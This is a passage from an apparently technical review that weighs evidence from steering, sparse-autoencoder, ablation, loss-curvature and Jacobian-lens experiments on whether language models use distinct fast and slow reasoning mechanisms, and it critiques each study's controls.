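Mehrafarin and Konstas made that kind of replacement on questions from 25 tasks. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each question twice, once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt for the answer alone. They saved the activation vector at every token of the reasoning, from a layer near the output. They then replaced the last vector of the answer-only prompt with each saved vector in turn and recorded whether the model answered correctly. On average, 17% of the vectors produced the right answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

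For each question, they averaged the vectors that worked (c⁺) and those that failed (c⁻), and formed the direction

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.

They then turned the last vector of the direct prompt to point along d, keeping its length the same, and let the model answer.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B: accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
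| Written reasoning | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct prompt, direction for that question | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Direct prompt, average direction for the task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |
| Direct prompt, average of failed vectors | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |

This initially appears to support the reuse account, in which slow processing is fast processing with stored results. The components that produce a direct answer can apparently also take an intermediate state from written reasoning and compute the answer from it.

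The support is weak, though, because the researchers needed the correct answer to choose the vectors. On a yes-or-no question, some vectors will make the model say yes and others no. If the right answer is yes, averaging only the vectors that lead to yes could produce a direction that passes that answer to the model. Results on Causal Judgement, a task with two possible answers, suggest that this happens. Qwen scored 56% answering directly and 55% after reasoning, and a probe could hardly tell the vectors that worked from those that failed (it scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). Yet the directions raised accuracy to 86%, and it is hard to see how except by supplying the answer.

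A simple control would be to build a direction for a particular wrong answer from the vectors that led the model to give it. If this direction produced the wrong answer as reliably as the original directions produced the right one, the originals would encode answers rather than a state from which the model can work one out.

The arithmetic results are stronger evidence that the vector does more than carry the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the steered Llama wrote 39 tokens on average, including short calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71". But in these cases the model no longer answers directly, even though it was given the direct prompt. It writes out a shorter version of its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the fast route can do the slow route's work without written steps.

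Steering with the average direction for a task gave accuracy equal to or slightly below that of the direct prompt, even on the questions used to compute the direction. But Lin and colleagues could use one direction for mathematics, science and programming. The difference makes sense if their direction affects how a model writes its reasoning, while solving a problem depends on information specific to that problem.

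The probes partly transferred between tasks. They scored above chance in 587 of 600 combinations in each model when trained on one task and tested on another. In Llama, the average score was 0.71 for tasks of the same type and 0.65 for tasks of different types, compared with 0.84 for new questions from the same task. Arithmetic had the least in common with the other types. Under the many-mechanisms account, a probe trained on one slow task should fail on others. These probes lost much of their accuracy but did not fail completely.

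### Features that appear only after reasoning training

The strongest claim for dedicated slow machinery comes from work with sparse autoencoders. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 features on a middle layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They chose ten words that suggest reflection or doubt and appear much more often in the model's output than in written solutions. They scored each feature by how active it was within a few tokens of these words, examined the top 200, and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

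To find out where these features came from, they trained an autoencoder on the ordinary Llama model and ordinary text, then continued its training with the reasoning model, reasoning text, or both. They counted a feature as present if the autoencoder had one pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
| --- | --- | --- |
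| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Ordinary | Reasoning | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

They conclude that the features emerge only after a model has been trained to reason. If so, slow processing would use parts that the fast model lacks, as the separate-circuits account predicts. But the 46 features came from an autoencoder trained on the reasoning model and partly on reasoning text. The last row largely repeats those conditions, so it should produce the most matches for almost any set of features. Making the same table for features unrelated to reasoning would show how much of the pattern is due to that overlap.

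The choice of features is a more basic problem. Reasoning training makes a model write "wait" and "perhaps" far more often, so it probably develops features that predict these words. Selecting features by their activity near such words will find these features whether or not they play any part in reasoning. A January 2026 paper, which vauban lists under the heading "Falsifying SAE Reasoning Features" (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder), argues that the selected features may respond to cues in the text instead of reasoning. One could test this by inserting hesitant words into a recipe and rewriting a careful proof without them. A feature for reasoning should be inactive on the recipe and active on the proof.

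Steering provides some evidence on the other side. Galichin and colleagues amplified ten features one at a time and report consistent gains from seven. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where the score rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more of the 30 problems. They had picked nine of the ten features because those features did best on MATH-500, one of the three tests they reported, so the gains on that test are probably too high.

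The feature with the largest gain shortened the reasoning slightly on all three tests, whereas another lengthened it by 20.5% on MATH-500 but produced a smaller gain there. If both belonged to one slow mode, amplifying either should have lengthened the reasoning. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), as summarised by vauban, similarly reports that disabling the 2.4% of features associated with words such as "wait" and "hmm" halved the length of responses without reducing accuracy, except on the hardest tests. Much of what distinguishes slow text from fast text may therefore contribute little to accuracy, at least on problems that aren't especially hard for the model.

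### Why a dial can hide two mechanisms

Steering can also make base models reason in the style of models trained to reason, and this effect may also be graded. That seems to support the graded account, but the averages could change smoothly even if steering only altered how often the model used each of two mechanisms. The same caveat applies to the intermediate models that Ziabari and colleagues trained.

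Lin and colleagues' figures can test the simplest version of this idea, in which steering sets only the share of slow responses and that share is the same for every problem. Average accuracy plotted against average length would then form a straight line, because each would be a weighted average of two fixed values. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a line from the results at α = 16 to those at α = −4 predicts 62.5% accuracy at the length the model wrote when α was 4. The model scored 71.0%, which is too far above the line for this kind of mixture.

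This test does not rule out more flexible mixtures. The model could use its slow mechanism only on hard problems, which would give it more accuracy for the same number of tokens. It could also switch between mechanisms from one step to the next, so that a medium-length response contained some fast steps and some slow ones.

An experimenter could look for such switching by steering at a middle strength and using a probe to score each step as fast or slow. The probe should read a layer below the steered ones, because steering can affect that layer only through the text the model has already written. Scores in two clusters would suggest that the model is switching, and a single cluster that moves gradually with the steering strength α would suggest that it isn't. However, two clusters could also come from a single mechanism that has learned two styles of writing. If there are two mechanisms,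 then after the fast one is disabled, steering should no longer shift the model towards fast responses, and its slow responses should stay as accurate as before.

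## Ablating components for recall and for reasoning

Ablation studies rarely compare fast and slow processing directly. Most instead compare recall, such as naming the capital of France, with reasoning, such as solving a puzzle in several steps. Yang and colleagues similarly divided performance into knowledge and reasoning. "Fast" here means using a short, well-practised internal route, whether or not the model writes something out.

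Recall and reasoning correspond only roughly to fast and slow processing. Recall can take several steps, since a model may have to retrieve a novel's author before it can name the author's birthplace. Some reasoning, such as concluding that Rex is a mammal because Rex is a dog and all dogs are mammals, is so well practised that it may take no longer than recalling a fact. If a model had separate fast and slow circuits, multi-step recall should depend on the same components as hard reasoning, and easy reasoning on the same components as simple recall.

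Recall also involves more than one ability. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) presents a method for finding attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Disabling these heads severely damaged retrieval from the prompt but left recall of stored facts, such as which country Paris is in, almost intact. An experimenter who tested recall with only one of these tasks would miss the components used for the other.

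### A double dissociation on 60 prompts

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. It used 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, some of them in pairs built from the same fact. For example, one prompt asked for the capital of France, and its partner asked which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe. Other reasoning prompts were linguistics puzzles, such as working out Chickasaw grammar from a few sentences with English translations and then translating new sentences.

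The researchers recorded activity at the last token of each prompt in all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each component, they calculated

d = (average on recall − average on reasoning) / pooled standard deviation.

About a third of the neurons (single units in the MLP blocks) had a d above 1 or below −1 and also passed a strict significance test. Of the attention heads, 239 specialised in recall, 219 specialised in reasoning, and 125 were mixed. The researchers checked that these labels were stable by dividing the data five ways and requiring at least 80% of the divisions to agree. They then zeroed or replaced the activity of the specialised components.

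| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, equal number | −2% | −2% |

The paper's text gives the effect of ablating the recall components on reasoning as 3%, but its table gives 2%. Taken at face value, the results rule out a single shared resource, because ablating each set of components harms its own task more than the other. But the experiment is small. If the figures are percentage points, a 15-point drop on 30 prompts is four or five questions.

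The paper also lacks most of the controls needed for a fair test. It describes the prompts as equal in difficulty but doesn't report how well the intact model did on them, and translating into Chickasaw is surely harder than naming the capital of France. The two sets of prompts also differ in subject and format, so a head that responds to unfamiliar words could be mistaken for a reasoning head. The researchers did remove random components, but they don't report testing the components they selected on new kinds of recall and reasoning.

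Choosing components by how active they are is risky. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) examined how models look up the address of a named computer. A ranking by correlation and a causal intervention identified the same neuron as responsible in only one of five models.

The paper by Fartale and colleagues is also inconsistent about where the specialised components are. It says that earlier layers mainly support recall and deeper ones reasoning. But it lists fifteen layers as consistently specialised for recall, including layer 25, and only three for reasoning (layers 1, 2 and 18). The table has one random control for both ablations, but a control that matches fifteen layers can't also match three. The abstract reports the same pattern in the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the methods section mentions only the one Qwen model, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral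 as future work.

Even a perfect replication couldn't show whether the heads form a continuum or two separate pools, because it would disable only the two ends of the range, as in the example with 100 heads. The evidence could come from the 125 mixed heads and the quarter of all heads with no significant preference, but the paper's histogram of effect sizes covers only the specialised heads.

### Specialisation by subject

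*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a larger study, found that components specialise by subject. It covers six models and 46 tasks, grouped into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Disabling the neurons most important for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Formal reasoning had the largest drop within its own domain, at 32.0%. Physical reasoning had a drop of 16.0% within its domain, about four times the drop in other domains.

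Three of the four domains are kinds of reasoning, so one general circuit for slow processing would not easily explain these results, which fit the many-mechanisms account better. However, the comparison with other domains includes language tasks, so it may understate how much the three kinds of reasoning have in common.

Components that serve reasoning can also matter for knowledge. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies three types of attention head involved in written deduction. Removing all three types reduced the models' reasoning to almost nothing. One model, phi-4, still scored 44.6% on a set of logic questions, but mostly by writing an incorrect chain of reasoning and then guessing. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, removing one type did about as much harm as removing random heads, whereas removing all three did significantly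 more. Some MMLU questions need reasoning, so this doesn't prove that the heads retrieve facts, but it shows that the models use them for more than logic puzzles.

The effect of random damage also varies between models. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), removing heads with specific roles in logical reasoning hurt Qwen3 models much more than removing random heads. One of those roles was retrieving facts, another sign that recall is part of reasoning. Removing either kind of head sharply reduced Mistral's accuracy, and the roles in Llama 3.1 weren't cleanly separated. A result from one model family may not hold for another.

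*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing a single critical layer cut accuracy on math problems by 60–80%, while the largest drops on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were 10–30%. The paper concludes that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers. But the math solutions are much longer than the trivia answers, which could produce the same gap even if both tasks depend on the same layers.

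### Memorised exceptions to a rule

A fairer comparison would use recalled and reasoned answers that look alike. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reason to Rote* by training small transformers on problems where 5% of the answers were wrong. No rule produces the wrong answers, so a model can learn them only by memorising them. It has to learn the rule behind the correct answers to get new questions right.

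One task was adding four-digit numbers, and the other was answering questions about invented people. For example, to name the crush of Adam's mentor, a model has to combine two facts from training, that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Drew is the intermediate result. The models memorised nearly all the false answers and still got nearly all new questions right.

Even when a model gave a memorised answer, it seemed to work out the correct one first. One layer before the end of the addition model, the logit lens gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the false sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the last layer, these figures were roughly 0% and 100%. Evans and Stanovich's account has the opposite order.

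The memorised answers also depended on the intermediate results. Du and colleagues trained probes to identify the intermediate person, such as Drew, and removed the directions that the probes used until the probes' accuracy fell below 10%. As expected, this reduced the probability of the correct answers to new questions. It also substantially reduced the probability of the memorised answers, though by less. A model could in principle have linked each question directly to its false answer instead, without using the intermediate person.

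Disabling attention heads only partly separated memory from reasoning. On the questions about people, removing any of the main heads badly damaged reasoning and damaged memory less. Two of these heads did the same job, so they were removed together. In the addition model, removing two heads that read the thousands digits harmed reasoning more, while removing two that read the hundreds digits harmed memory more.

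The addition result probably reflects which digits each kind of answer requires, although it looks like a double dissociation. Working out the first digit of 3536 + 4028 requires the 3 and the 4, and the remaining digits matter only for a possible carry. Recalling the memorised answer, 6108, requires the other digits too, because they identify the sum. As in Plaut's network, the model's parts carry different information, and the tasks depend on that information to different degrees.

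An intervention on the MLP neurons separated recall from reasoning more clearly, though in one direction only. The false answers depended on small changes to neurons the model already used for addition. One of these neurons was normally active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activity for 3536 + 4028, which is 7564, fell from 2.07 to 0.18 once the model had memorised a false answer. When the researchers restored the neurons' activity from before memorisation, the model largely lost the false answers but could still add.

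In these models, then, recall depends on reasoning. This counts against two independent sets of components, but it isn't quite what the reuse account predicts, since that account has reasoning depend on recall. Exceptions to a rule are also an unusual kind of memory, because recalling one means overriding a calculation. Recalling the name of France's capital doesn't, so a model could store it quite differently. The models were also small and gave their answers without written steps.

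### Removing weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed parts of a larger model's weights without first labelling them as recall or reasoning. They ranked the parts by curvature, which measures how quickly a model's predictions get worse as its weights move in a given direction. If the loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is at a minimum, moving the weights a small distance ε in a direction with curvature c raises it by about ½cε².

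The loss on a memorised passage usually has high curvature in some weight directions, because a small change to the weights that store the passage is enough to ruin recall. But these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose moving the weights in one direction raises the loss by 1 on each of 1,000 texts, while moving them in another raises it by 100 on a single text and leaves the rest unchanged. The average increases are 1 and 0.1, so the second direction looks flat on average even though one passage depends on it heavily. Removing directions that are flat on average should therefore damage memorised text and spare whatever many texts rely on.

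The method, applied to a weight matrix W, has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. Record each vector a that enters W and each gradient g at its output, which shows how the loss would change if the output changed.
2. Average the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ over all tokens. Find the eigenvectors of the two resulting matrices, which are the directions along which the recorded vectors vary independently.
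3. Rewrite W as a sum of components, each combining one direction from each matrix. Estimate a component's curvature by multiplying the amounts of variation along its two directions.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The researchers edited MLP blocks in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B. The table shows some of their results, ordered by the share of the original score that the model kept.

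| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reciting 48 tokens of training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting the last 8 tokens of famous quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
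| Following directions | 70.8% | 62.4% | 88% |
| TriviaQA with a source in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Working out who is lying | 82.4% | 82.8% | 100% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The edit hurt arithmetic more than factual recall, although a word problem takes several steps and a trivia question may take one. The damage therefore didn't decrease steadily from fast tasks to slow ones. Merullo and colleagues found that the edit barely affected recall of common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but reduced accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives by 78%. The common facts were probably among the kinds that appeared most often in training.

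One word problem shows how damage to a fast step can cause an error in slow reasoning. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 80 and 160, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The reuse account predicts this kind of error, but this is a single example, and not all of the edited model's answers stayed this close to the original model's.

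The logic results are harder to reconcile with that account, because the edit harmed recall but left some kinds of multi-step reasoning intact. Difficulty can't easily explain this, since the unedited model scored higher on the recitation tests than on logic. Logic may rely on fast steps that the edit didn't affect.

Differences in scoring exaggerate the range. Reciting 48 tokens exactly requires every token to be right, so an independent 7% chance of error on each would leave only about 3% of the passages intact. Some logic scores also had little room to fall. On a test of formal fallacies, the model went from 54% to 52%, where guessing would give about 50%. The gain on true-or-false expressions may not reflect better reasoning. In the paper's example of an improvement, the edited model still wrongly evaluated "False or not True" as true. It reached the right answer only because it then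 joined this result to "False" with "and", which gives false whatever the first value is.

The researchers also chose which layers to edit, and how much to remove, by looking for settings that suppressed memorised text while preserving general performance. This selection therefore accounts for some of the separation between recall of memorised text and general performance.

After ablation, the tasks range from those that lose most of their score to those that lose almost none, with arithmetic and factual recall in the middle. If each task relied on only one of two separate pools of weights, one would expect most tasks to fall near the two extremes. But two separate pools could still produce this range if some tasks used both. For example, a word problem that used one pool for arithmetic and the other for logic would fall between recitation and pure logic. Determining whether the weights themselves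 form a continuum therefore requires measuring the weights, not just task scores.

Merullo and colleagues divided the components of each matrix into four bands by curvature. In one layer, the half with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. The two middle bands fell between these results, in order of curvature. This fits a continuum, although four bands are too few to rule out a boundary inside one of them.

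### Removing heads in order

Another way to include the middle of the distribution is to rank every head and remove them one after another. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, did this in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. They recorded the strength of each head's output at every token as the models solved ten school word problems. For each pair of heads, they estimated how well the two outputs at one token predicted the two at the next. They separated information that only the pair together provided (composition) from information that both heads carried individually (preservation). Each head's score was

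S = average composition with all other heads − average preservation with all other heads.

Heads with high scores, called composition heads because they combine information, were mostly in the interior layers. Those with low scores, called preservation heads, were more common near the input and output. The researchers then removed heads from highest score to lowest, from lowest to highest, and in random order, excluding the first and last layers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they removed composition heads first and slowest when they removed preservation heads first. The decline from random removal was generally in between.

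This ordering suggests that the score measures something relevant to reasoning, and it covers every head in the ranking rather than just two selected groups. But the researchers tested accuracy only on GSM8K, so the composition heads might matter just as much for recalling facts. In that case, they would be the model's most important heads overall, not heads specific to reasoning. The preservation heads aren't necessarily specific to recall either, since a model also has to carry information forward when it reasons.

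*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses a design that could be adapted to answer this question. It ranks attention heads by their sensitivity to content and, separately, to abstract structure. For each ranking, it removes the top head, then the top two, and so on up to half of the model's heads. At each step, it also removes five random sets of the same size, drawn from heads outside both top groups.

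An experimenter could combine this control with the composition ranking and test recall and reasoning after each removal, using several subjects and matched difficulty. If the heads form two pools, recall should stay almost unchanged until all the reasoning heads are gone, then start to fall. If they form a continuum, recall should start to fall earlier and decline gradually. Existing ablations support partial specialisation, in which some components matter more for one kind of task and others matter for both, but they include too few measurements of intermediate components to show whether a boundary exists.

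## Suppressing the representations a model is poised to put into words

The ablations described so far disable parts of a network, such as heads, neurons and weights. Researchers can instead leave every part running and change the information that passes between them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on several of Anthropic's Claude models. They are the most direct test so far of whether both fast and slow processing occur within a single forward pass. Here, "fast" processing uses information by a well-practised internal route, and "slow" processing works through an intermediate result held in the model's activations.

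Gurnee and colleagues started from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it. People can report this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. The researchers looked for representations in a language model that could be used in the same ways, beginning with those the model could put into words.

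### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The logit lens reads an intermediate vector as if it were already in the last layer's format. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first translates the vector into that format:

1. Run the model on a text, and pick a layer ℓ and a token position t.
2. Work out how a small change to each number in the vector there would change each number in the final layer's vectors, at position t and at every later position t′. If raising one number by 0.01 raises another by 0.03, the rate of change is 3. The table of all these rates is called a Jacobian matrix.
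3. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts, which leaves one matrix J(ℓ) for each layer.

In symbols,

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t′ ≥ t,

and the readout is

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ))),

where W is the model's output matrix. If J(ℓ) changed nothing, this would be the logit lens.

The average removes effects that depend on a particular text, leaving a general tendency to make the model say a word. Including later positions means the word need not be the next one. For a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, which supports the worry that a lens trained to match the output can skip the intermediate steps.

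The J-lens gives each token its own direction at each layer. Since there are more tokens than dimensions, almost any activation can be written as a sum of enough of these directions. The J-space is therefore limited to sums of a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. A real activation has a part in the J-space and a larger part outside it.

Gurnee and colleagues could then exchange one concept for another. If an activation h contains an amount a of the direction for "Spanish" and b of the direction for "French", the swap produces

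h′ = h + (a − b)(v_French − v_Spanish).

With a = 3 and b = 0.5, the new activation has 0.5 of "Spanish" and 3 of "French", and the rest of the activation stays the same. To ablate a concept, they removed its direction from the activation.

### Exchanging an unspoken step

In one example, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

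The direction for "ant" might have contained part of the direction for "6" and so changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that later layers used the concept to find the answer.

They also tested whether the J-space affected the model's answers more than the rest of the activation did. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. Only 10–15% of the resulting vector's variance was in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%. When they held the concept's J-space values fixed during the second swap, its success rate fell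 to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

Longer calculations produce a series of intermediate results. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the value 21 reached the top of Opus 4.5's readout about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last layers. Changing each value was effective at about the depth where the lens found it. The reuse account predicts this delay between steps, which Csordás and colleagues did not see in their own arithmetic example. The two groups used different models and methods, so either result may be specific to its setting.

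In Sonnet 4.5, swapping 42 for 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result there. If so, even a three-step calculation combines both kinds of processing.

### Two uses of the same information

These experiments show that slow processing can depend on the J-space. To test whether fast processing can work without it, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks that required the same piece of information. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question.

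| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

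Across eight passages, the answers to questions like the first four followed the swap almost every time, but the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, so a probe would have found it even in those where changing it made little difference.

The first row is the least surprising, since the method selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The next three are better evidence, because the model had to retrieve "Bonjour" and "Franc" using the new language. A weakness of the last two rows is that the swap covered only the question, so attention heads could still attend directly to the Spanish words in the passage. The model can evidently continue the passage without a correct label in the question, but it might do worse if the label were wrong in the passage too.

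The second experiment did cover every position. Language models can track how many characters are in a line, which helps them break text into lines of consistent width. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven passages and three tasks: continuing the text with suitable line breaks, stating the number of characters in a line, and giving the first letter of that number. For a line of 46 characters, the model answered "46" and "F" (for "forty-six"). After a swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered "65" and "S", but its line breaks didn't move.

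However, the readout contained essentially no numbers when the model was only continuing the text. By the formula above, a swap changes little when neither direction is active, because a − b is close to zero. The swap's failure to move the line breaks is therefore weak evidence on its own. The stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly with no count in the readout, and that the count appeared when a question needed it. Numbers were most common in the readout during the first-letter task, where the model had to do something further with the count, even though that answer contains no number.

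In the language experiment, the information was in the J-space, but two tasks didn't depend on its being there. In the line-length experiment, the information was missing from the J-space until a task required it.

Instructions can also change the J-space without changing the rest of the activation. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout. A probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded to the instruction, though it did respond to real Python code. In the reverse case, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, but "past" ranked far down the readout. The model can apparently represent the same property in two forms, only one of which is tied to the property's name.

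A further experiment compared saying a word with avoiding it. For example, a sentence mentioning croissants and the Louvre implies France, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for the implied word between 38% and 54% of the way through the network left the first task largely intact, but in the second task the model said the word by mistake about five times as often across 63 such items. Removing the direction nearer the output made the model less likely to say the word in either task.

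The model seems to be overriding a tempting answer here, which Hu and colleagues could not establish from readouts alone. It needs an early representation of the concept to avoid it, but not to name it. The two effects run in opposite directions, as in a double dissociation, but both came from removing the same concept at different depths. They therefore separate two stages in the use of one concept, which is a weaker result than separating a fast circuit from a slow one.

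### Removing the ten strongest directions

Each swap involves one or two concepts that the researchers chose in advance. To test the J-space more generally, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position over a band of layers. They kept any direction whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

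At most positions in ordinary text, suppressing the J-space directions changed the predicted next token much less often than it changed answers to two-step questions. Where the prediction did change, the model had usually needed to work out something about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without these directions, it wrote a fluent but more generic continuation. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero under heavy ablation.

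The researchers then ran fourteen tasks, with the intact Haiku 4.5 as a benchmark for a smaller model.

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, translation, summarising, trivia questions, writing sonnets |
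| Depends on written reasoning | School word problems (GSM8K), which suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps |

The mathematics comparison keeps the subject and the problems the same. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model writing out its reasoning writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This is plausible, especially since random errors would have harmed the long solutions more than the short answers.

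The other results are harder to interpret because the tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. The five tasks that were largely unaffected require a label, a choice or words copied from a passage, while those on which the model did worse mostly require it to produce its own words. A J-lens direction makes the model more likely to say a word now or later, so removing ten of these directions could harm free answers even when they require no reasoning. The exemption for likely next tokens doesn't cover a word that the model would say five tokens later. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by testing two-step questions as multiple choice and easy one-step questions without options.

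Trivia answers fell well below Haiku's level, while performance on MMLU, which tests knowledge and some reasoning, was nearly unaffected. Yet Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Some trivia questions take more than one step, but the pattern doesn't match a simple division between recall and reasoning.

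The ablation removed ten directions per position, although the same summary describes it as deleting the J-space entirely. The researchers estimate that about 25 directions are typically active, so a task the model could still do might have used the other fifteen or so. It might also have used concepts that the J-lens cannot find, because each direction corresponds to a single token and many words, such as "photosynthesis", take several. The results are therefore better evidence that some tasks need the J-space than that other tasks can be done without it.

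### A small store in the middle layers

J-lens readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers show the token the model is about to write. Between about 38% and 92% of the depth, the readouts show more abstract content, which often persists from one token to the next. The boundaries look fairly sharp, but Gurnee and colleagues note that sampling only some layers makes them look sharper than they are, and that the transition is more gradual in some models. The lens may also work badly in early layers, so they can't rule out similar content there.

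To estimate how much the J-space holds, the researchers rebuilt activations from more and more J-lens directions, stopping when the next one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically took about 25 directions. Those directions explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activations' variance than random directions did.

However, 25 directions don't amount to 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far, and a single layer contained one or two. When the list was of animals, nearly all 80 words appeared in the readout after the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't read yet, because it was representing the category. When the list changed to colours, the animals soon disappeared.

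Two tasks can also compete for this space. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while silently concentrating on other things. Two ideas, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. An idea and the answer to a silent calculation shared a token far less often (9%, compared with 29% expected by chance). Adding the second task also reduced how often the answer appeared prominently anywhere in the response, from 95% to 72%. A limited store used for calculation resembles working memory, which Evans and Stanovich use to distinguish the two types of thinking.

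Global workspace theory also predicts ignition, in which a faint or ambiguous signal enters the workspace suddenly and fully as it gets stronger, instead of by degrees. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation changed steadily with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. Near that threshold, the middle layers usually represented one country in any given sentence, but which country varied from sentence to sentence.

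This is good evidence that the network settles on one reading of an ambiguous input, but much weaker evidence for a boundary between two kinds of processing. The part of the activation outside the J-space also became sharply divided, though somewhat later and less cleanly. The experiment varied which country the model represented, not whether it processed that country quickly or deliberately. To show a boundary between quick and deliberate processing, an experiment would need to use questions that gradually become less routine and find that the model's dependence on the J-space jumps at some point.

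### Shared components and an unfinished test

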